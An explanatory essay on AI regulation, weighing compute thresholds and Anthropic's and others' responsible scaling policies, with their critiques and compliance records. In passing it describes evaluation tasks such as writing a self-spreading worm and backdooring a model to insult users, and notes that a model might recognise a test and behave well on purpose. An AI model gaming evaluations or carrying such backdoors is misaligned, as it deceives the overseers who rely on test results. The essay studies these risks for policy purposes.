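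The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model further in post-training. The EU and California also count the compute used in this later stage. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### A filter or a measure of danger?

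*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) supports thresholds but argues that regulators should use them only as a first filter, to find models that deserve a closer look, because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a model needs.

Proponents argue that compute suits legal thresholds because it is linked to capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it fails. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, which gives regulators early warning. A cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing how the model works. Since compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model.

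Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds as governments had written them were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute to train. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, which leaves little basis for choosing 10^25 over 10^26.

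Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker overlooked the purpose of thresholds, which is to filter models rather than measure their danger. They have a point, since a filter can be useful despite errors that would make a measure of danger unreliable. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork. But a filter that misses dangerous models is useless, so the case for compute thresholds still depends on several assumptions about how compute produces capability.

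### Falling compute requirements

One of these premises is that a dangerous capability will go on needing roughly as much compute as it does today. It fails because researchers keep finding better model designs, training data and training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on a single scale and estimated how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same point on it. Their answer was about six times less. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP now, then it will take

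10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in one year, and

10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two.

It drops below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, this would take about 25 months, which is still a short time by the standards of legislation.

A strong model can fall well below the thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, the base for the R1 model that rivaled OpenAI's o1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so only those 37 billion count in the formula. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold.

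The sixfold figure may overstate how quickly small developers benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In his invented example, a new design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A gain measured at the frontier may therefore be smaller in smaller runs.

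Lawmakers can respond by changing the threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. It should be raised if models near the threshold turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper computing brings many small companies above it.

How quickly a threshold can be revised also matters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and then every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall sixfold between annual reports.

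### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Adding up a model's operations is informative only if each operation contributes about equally to its abilities. This was close enough to true in 2024, because pretraining used nearly all the compute. Heim and Koessler even advised regulators to leave post-training out of the count, because it usually added about 1% to the total, developers repeated it many times for the same model, and the research linking compute to performance dealt with pretraining. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they saw no practical way to include this effect in the count.

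Developers then greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. In 2025, writers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. They estimate that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer.

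If a developer used an extra 10% of compute for post-training on a run the size of Llama 3.1's, the total would rise from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who looked only at the total would see almost no difference between two models with very different abilities. Counting post-training compute, as the EU and California do, therefore makes the total more complete but doesn't make it a good guide to capability.

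### Distillation and borrowed models

A count of operations can also leave out much of the work that made a model capable. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it for internal use, and then trains a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher is above both thresholds and the student is below both, even though the public will use the student. Because the same company trained both, regulators may at least know about the teacher. They have less information when a company trains a student on the answers of a competitor's public model.

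Rules on which compute to count help only partly. The EU counts the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, but the American order left it out. Epoch AI adds that regulators ignore the compute that goes into reward models, the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

Companies can also start from someone else's model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into an experimental model called R1-Zero, raising its score on a mathematics contest from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining, so a company that did the same to another company's model would stay under the one-third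 limit.

### Compute spent on answers

A model can perform better after training ends if it uses more inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model. Judging a model by its training compute misses this improvement. A model needs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token it writes, or 8.1 × 10^11 for one with 405 billion parameters. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 100 times as much compute and may be much better, but the training total stays the same.

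Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that o3, a later OpenAI model, did significantly better when it could use tools. It also cites Claude Code, a product that makes Anthropic's models better at programming by connecting them to other software.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none imposes a duty tied to inference. It still describes training thresholds as a useful way to identify potentially capable models early. There is good reason to agree, because longer reasoning works best on a model that is already strong, and the strongest models have generally come from developers with a lot of compute. The greater danger is from middling models just below the threshold, which a wealthy user could run for long enough to match a stronger model.

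### The number of models above each line

Fixed compute thresholds miss dangerous models as algorithms improve, and they also capture more ordinary models as training budgets grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. They give each range a 90% chance of containing the true number. To make the forecast, they projected the total compute that developers would use for training each year, then divided it among large and small models in proportions based on past years.

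They also expect the number of models added to grow each year. A regulator could therefore spend most of its time on models that are unremarkable by 2028 and fail to examine a more efficient, more dangerous one. But the forecast assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute among models much as they have in the past. New evidence from Anthropic casts doubt on that assumption, at least for the higher threshold.

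### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is about using a different measure, pretraining loss, to pace AI development. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

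The statement says "most", so it allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI companies' training runs, notes in a reply to backslashN that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute.

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new "frontier model", which it defines as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't meet that definition, however capable it is. Anthropic must still publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risks, as long as one of its models has crossed the threshold. A company that reached the frontier without ever making a run that large would have to publish neither document. The EU's lower threshold probably covers most of these Claude models, and the Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk because of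 its capabilities.

On November 30, the former Trump adviser David Sacks objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. He said leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more. According to the disclosure, most of the year's Claude models are within a factor of ten of the threshold. His concern about smaller developers still stands, though lawmakers could exempt them by other means.

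Almost nobody outside Anthropic could have known this earlier, because the formula, though simple, requires parameter and token counts that companies keep secret. Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Nesov guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the early Opus 4 models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on figures that companies report and have no independent technical means of checking them.

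For people who hope to enforce an international limit on AI, hidden training runs are the bigger worry. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that such a limit can work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models trained below the threshold are harmless. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, a secret project could do a great deal with a fairly small cluster. Nesov replies that the most dangerous capabilities may still require more compute.

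### Three ways to repair a threshold

A legislature could define the threshold relative to the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Hooker favored thresholds that move over time, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this version would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would help a regulator plan its staffing. But a model doesn't become less dangerous because bigger ones exist. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year, from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A developer could then train a 10^26 FLOP model without the review it would have needed a year earlier. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may not disclose.

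Lawmakers can instead set thresholds based on a developer's revenue or spending. California already does this in part by reserving its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes it as covering anyone who has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

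A company's total spending is harder to disguise through its choice of training methods than the compute used in a single run, because the total includes teacher models, reward models and experiments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Over a year, that rate would be about 400 times Michigan's minimum, whatever the size of any one training run. Revenue is a worse test, since a start-up with billions from investors may have none. Either test would miss a small team that builds something dangerous cheaply.

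The remaining option is to base legal duties on what a model can do. This avoids the doubts about counting compute, because it doesn't matter whether a capability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a teacher model. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better guide to risk than compute, but it is harder to measure, and regulators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that evaluations don't address unknown ways a model might go wrong.

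Capability tests also need a filter, because someone has to decide which of many thousands of models to test. It now looks better to filter by company spending and use compute thresholds for early notice of unusually large training runs. That combination would have covered Anthropic's 2026 models without anyone having to guess their training compute.

### What was foreseeable in 2024

Both sides of the 2024 debate foresaw that algorithmic progress would make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Hooker made this central to her argument, and Heim and Koessler gave it as a reason to revise thresholds regularly. Governments that assumed a fixed number would last were wrong from the start, though the EU's power to amend its threshold shows that legislators partly understood this. Distillation was also familiar by then, since DistilBERT dates from 2019. Hooker had also noted that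 step-by-step reasoning and tools could improve a model without further training.

Neither side foresaw how much reinforcement learning and long reasoning would soon contribute. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act, so Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore the rest was reasonable. Circumstances changed when OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, a few months after both papers appeared. Kaplan's disclosure, by contrast, revealed that the 10^26 threshold had already been missing important models for months.

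Fashion explains the number's spread better than its loss of favor. The figure of 10^26 passed from Biden's order into his administration's AI Diffusion Rule and then into California's law, with little new argument for that value. Copying it had a practical benefit, since the Reason Foundation warns that developers would struggle to follow a different definition in every state. But sharing a number also meant that one company's disclosure could call several laws into question at once.

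## The case for evaluations and responsible scaling policies

A compute threshold can identify which models to inspect, but someone still has to inspect them and act on the results. In 2023 and 2024, the safety community's favorite proposal was for AI companies to test their own models for dangerous abilities and promise in advance how they would respond. Much of the idea came from METR, the testing organization that grew out of Paul Christiano's nonprofit and was called ARC Evals until late 2023. Christiano did much of the intellectual work, and Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea and pitched it to companies.

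The proposal came when governments wanted something more specific to ask for than ethics principles. ARC Evals had also tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources, which showed that outside testing was possible. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) called for such tests to inform decisions about training, release and security. The paper's 21 authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, so the idea had support inside the companies that would have to carry it out.

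### Tests, pledges and policies

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A capability evaluation would measure whether the model can do this, but nobody would have to act on the result. The developer could also make a general voluntary pledge, such as promising to test every model before release, but it could keep that promise while ignoring the test results.

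In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a specified ability, it will put safeguards against misuse and theft in place, and will delay release or further development until it has done so. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's published set of such commitments and its rules for testing models and checking that staff comply. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) adds that a good policy should let outsiders criticize it and prevent rushed or secretive changes.

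### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic put the first RSP into effect on September 19, 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It covered only catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which match a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic loosely based them on the US government's biosafety levels, which match laboratory precautions to the danger of the germs handled.

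| Level | Abilities | Safeguards for storing the model | Safeguards for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2, in Anthropic's judgment) | Security against opportunistic thieves | Refusal of harmful requests, rules for users, detection of misuse |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that terrorists and criminals are unlikely to defeat, and that states can defeat only at significant expense | World-class experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail |
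| ASL-4 | Anthropic promised a definition before it trained an ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |

Stored models need their own safeguards because a thief can retrain a stolen model to stop refusing dangerous requests. For the same reason, a model counted as ASL-3 if extra work at less than 1% of its training cost could bring it to that level, however well it behaved in ordinary use.

Anthropic also had to avoid overshooting a level in the middle of a training run. It promised to test its models every three months, and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted upward for improvements in method. It aimed to design the tests so that they would give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. Suppose the warning is set to come at 10^25 FLOP and the danger begins at 6 × 10^25. In the worst case, Anthropic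 tests a model just below 10^25 and finds nothing. The next test comes just below 4 × 10^25, so the warning still arrives before the danger, with a factor of

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

to spare. The quarterly tests were for improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompting or tools. Such improvements can be large enough for a single new technique to use up the whole margin between two tests. The arithmetic also assumes that someone can estimate where the danger begins, and Anthropic acknowledged a year later that it could not predict the margin with confidence.

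### One threshold, from test to consequence

Autonomy was one of two grounds for classifying a model as ASL-3. Anthropic wanted early warning of a model that could gather resources, copy itself and keep running on the internet without human help. Anthropic's provisional test had five tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a worm that would spread to poorly secured computers and run an AI agent on each. Another was to alter an open-source model so that it insulted anyone who asked about its birthday but otherwise behaved normally.

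A model had ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 a try, and passed the task if it succeeded once. It crossed the threshold by passing at least half of the tasks, which here means three. This made the test very sensitive. If a model succeeds on one try in ten, and the tries are independent, its chance of passing a task is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

A model that fails nine attempts out of ten on each of the five tasks has about a 77% chance of passing three or more of them, so the test would usually give a warning about it.

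If a model passes three tasks partway through training and ASL-3 security is ready, Anthropic activates that security and continues training, provided it has also defined ASL-4. If the security isn't ready, Anthropic must pause training and investigate. If it finds that the test was too sensitive, it writes a new one, updates the policy and resumes training. If it finds that the model is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the security is in place. If the model has already passed the danger point, staff must lock down access to it immediately, and senior managers decide whether to delete it. Even after training resumes, Anthropic can't release an ASL-3 model until expert testers have tried and failed to get help with causing a catastrophe from it.

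Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and to have a designated officer report to the board on compliance every quarter. But the company that wants to continue training still makes the decisive judgment about whether its own test was wrong.

### The premises behind the lever

The argument for RSPs depends on tests that detect danger in time. Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), put the chance that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its policy, argued that with careful engineering, evaluators can reliably find out what a model could do if it tried, but that nobody yet knew how to find out what it would try to do. His plan therefore relied on capability tests while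 models were too weak to take control from people. After that, developers would have to understand their models' inner workings well enough to rule out deception, or stop.

Even capability tests had known weaknesses. Shevlane and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that step-by-step reasoning could significantly improve its performance. They also warned that a model might recognize a test and behave well on purpose. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the ideal experiment, in which people without expertise try to build and release a real weapon, half of them with the model's help. Since nobody can run that experiment, most testers asked models questions about biology or chemistry instead. A model that does badly on those questions probably can't replace an expert adviser, but one that does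 well may or may not be dangerous, so these tests are most useful while models are still weak.

Responsible scaling policies also need a recognizable line for a model to cross. Karnofsky's example was a model that gives a malicious, college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. Hubinger thought the exact line mattered little because he expected most dangerous abilities to improve together. But if a model can remain neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous for a long time, people may never agree that it has crossed the line.

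The case also depends on companies keeping their promises, or at least finding it embarrassing to break them. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which a company that wanted to train a stronger model would first have to solve the safety problems in its way. Hubinger observed that companies are more willing to give up possible future gains than gains they already have, which makes strict promises about future models easier to obtain. The same tendency makes those promises harder to keep, because the company already has the gains by the time the promises apply.

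Supporters expected voluntary practice to become regulation, and did not expect embarrassment to be enough for long. Hubinger thought governments were good at stepping in when 80% of an industry had accepted a standard and the rest were going ahead without it. Karnofsky sketched a schedule in which more institutions would publish commitments over one to two years, followed by formal standards and outside audits. He thought regulation might be possible in as little as about two years. Meanwhile, companies would find out which tests and safeguards were practical.

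Finally, people who disagree about the danger must be able to agree on conditions. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can support an if-then commitment because it should soon bring safeguards, and someone who thinks the danger is decades away can support it because it requires little beyond testing until then. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky hoped this would produce a much broader consensus than any campaign for an immediate pause.

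### Karnofsky's goals and METR's escape clause

In February 2026, Karnofsky, by then working at Anthropic, said that RSPs were originally meant to give companies an urgent reason to develop safeguards, to try out practices that could feed into regulation, and to build shared knowledge of AI's risks and possible remedies. He said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. His earlier writing broadly supports this. In the Carnegie paper, he warned that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that nobody should expect them to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

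However, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, Anthropic had called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP, so readers had good reason to take the commitment as a firm promise.

METR suggested an escape clause for cases where pausing would only let careless rivals overtake a careful company. The company could continue scaling if it believed its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep testing its models and working with governments on limits that would apply to every company, including itself.

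Anthropic adopted a narrower exception. It could imagine substantially loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not because it was losing customers to another American company. It would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible.

### From one company to sixteen

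The first pledges were general. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to test their models before release, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, and eight more companies joined in September. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues. But the companies did not specify any test result that would stop a release.

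The British government then took up METR's idea under the name "responsible capability scaling" and asked leading companies to publish their policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The summit's declaration expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, two of the areas in which companies were starting to test their models.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. It rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024 with a list of "critical capability levels". It was looser than the other two because DeepMind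 would choose the safeguards for each level case by case. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind could pause or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

Later that month, sixteen companies from around the world signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies would define thresholds of intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces their pledge "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not. This was the strictest form of if-then commitment, but each company set its own thresholds, and governments offered only advice. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes an exception that let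 companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree.

The idea of RSPs had spread from one company to sixteen in eight months, before any model had reached ASL-3 and tested Anthropic's willingness to pause. The signatories therefore could not have been responding to evidence that RSPs worked. Some were probably persuaded by the argument, but governments were also asking for commitments, and refusing would have looked bad once competitors had agreed.

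### A substitute for a pause?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause, and some campaigners thought RSPs gave companies a respectable reason to keep developing AI. They argued that people who privately believed development should already have stopped ought to say so, instead of promoting policies that would let it continue.

Hubinger replied that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have in mind a condition for ending it, and could ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP, which was a more concrete request than "pause". This is a good answer to people who would let development continue until tests show danger. But an RSP also determines when a pause begins, and Hubinger's argument doesn't help those who thought one should begin immediately.

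Karnofsky was closer to that position than his support for RSPs suggested. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon, and wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him. But he worried about a partial pause, because if governments banned large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought a US law against training larger models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, but that executive orders that the next president might overturn would be bad. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

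Christiano estimated that very good RSPs could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He thought a lasting global pause that also covered chip production would cut it further, but saw little prospect of one without much clearer evidence of danger. One reader replied to Karnofsky that surveys showed considerable public support for a pause. The two sides therefore disagreed about politics at least as much as about AI. Whether someone sees RSPs as a distraction from a pause or as the best available restraint depends on whether they think a pause is achievable.

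METR originally called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" in a post preserved in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*. On October 26, 2023, it revised the post in response to the criticism, stressing that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

### The comparison with ordinary risk management

Siméon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, had been studying safety standards in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he compared RSPs with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. An organization that follows such a standard decides how much risk is acceptable, looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each problem is, and adds precautions until the total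 risk is acceptable. As an example of an acceptable level, American regulators require a reactor design to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year.

RSPs did not put a number on risk. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, and Campos asked whether that meant 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Without a figure, nobody can tell after an accident whether the company was reckless or unlucky. He also objected that Anthropic tested only for a few dangers it had already thought of, whereas the worst nuclear accidents had surprised engineers. When he asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew, they put the annual chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system well above 1%, and as high as 5%. The poll was informal, but if their estimates were even roughly right, the word "responsible" was misleading. Campos proposed "voluntary safety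 commitments" instead. Christiano partly agreed, accepting that people could reasonably say a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction was not being responsible.

A commenter on Campos's post conceded that RSPs were insufficient but argued that this was beside the point, because early rules make better ones easier to pass and AI's growing economic importance would keep creating opportunities for new policy. Another possible defense is that regulators can set a numerical risk limit for reactors because engineers understand how reactors fail, while any number for an AI model in 2023 would have been a guess. Campos had already answered that the nuclear industry began estimating probabilities in the 1970s, when it also understood its risks poorly, and improved with practice. His argument is stronger, since even a poor estimate gives outsiders something to dispute. *Responsible Scaling*,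 from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), later gave an example of such numbers. If a company set its ASL-4 threshold at a 1 in 10,000 annual risk before safeguards, its ASL-3 threshold would be 1 in a million.

### Promises a company can rewrite

Anthropic could change its policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it had created to represent the public interest. It promised to publish any change before acting on it. Christiano thought this process would at least make changes deliberate, but he wanted effective independent oversight. Campos called METR's escape clause a "white knight clause" that nullified commitments, because every developer thinks it is the good one and could use the clause to justify racing. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted a weaker version of the clause.

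Supporters replied that the policies had to be easy to change because the science was so new. Anthropic called its commitments an early iteration, and METR expected outside criticism to make later versions stronger. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a LessWrong post, relayed the complaint that this confused METR's ideal policy with the only one a company had adopted. Policymakers might hear about the ideal and assume companies were already following it.

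Campos asked for an example from any industry of a voluntary framework that had become substantially stronger within five years. He noted that aviation had improved that much, but over decades and after many crashes. The supporters' best answer was regulation, because a company's board can't vote to rewrite a law. But governments would have to act before the promises became hard to keep, and Campos doubted that they had enough time.

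## What companies did with their voluntary commitments

The eight White House pledges of 2023 were general. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned them into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, the parameters that a thief would need to run a stolen model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

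The rubric measured disclosure, so a company that had excellent security but never described it scored zero, the same as a company with no security. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. But the pledges were meant to reassure outsiders, who couldn't tell these two companies apart.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then. It used 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company finds, analyzes and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

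This rubric was stricter than the Seoul pledge and reflects the comparison with ordinary risk management that Campos had been making since 2023. However, almost none of the frameworks named a capability level at which development would stop, and this finding bears directly on the pledge.

### Anthropic's record before 2026

Anthropic's promises were more precise, so its lapses were easier to identify. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy without updating the policy, which didn't make clear whether an update was required. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. This matters more than the delay, because tests without those techniques can understate what a model can do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed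 minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy first became burdensome in May 2025, when the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked on the policy full-time, believes it made Anthropic's models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their rules, than they would otherwise have been. The protection mainly covers chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, largely because the policy called for them. Other staff had to integrate the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep running costs low, help customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude used the classifiers too. These jobs fell to teams with different managers and priorities, and the policy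 gave them a shared goal.

Anthropic also published a report explaining why it thought it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues proposed loosening a safeguard, people often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain why in the next update.

He is an insider describing his own project, and even he is unsure that the work deserved all the attention it got. But his account is specific, and it supports the modest claim that the written targets in an RSP can get a company to do safety work it would otherwise have neglected, at least when the work doesn't require the company to slow down.

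Security was a less clear success. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a large model slow to steal. Karnofsky thinks the staffing was good but the limits had mixed value, since the effort might have done more good elsewhere. People at the company were also confused about what the standard required. The month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a foreign state. Previously, the standard had exempted only the most sophisticated state-recruited insiders.

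### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI both made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how the exception in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grew. The 2023 version allowed looser rules only in an "extreme emergency". In a footnote to the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

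OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

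These clauses respond to a real difficulty. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%.

If one company stops, the other four still leave a risk of

1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 3.9%.

If one of five competing AI companies stops development out of caution, it gives up its business to remove about a fifth of the danger, and perhaps less if its customers and researchers move to a careless rival. All five companies can reason this way, and if each acts on it alone, none of them stops. A promise that lapses when competitors misbehave is therefore weakest during a race, when the public most needs it.

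### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its policy. According to Williams and Freund, its main justification was a collective action problem: if Anthropic slowed down and others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

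| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| Theft by foreign states | Protection required at higher capability levels | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Work toward published safety goals, once AI doubles the pace of progress |
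| Public account of risk | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months |

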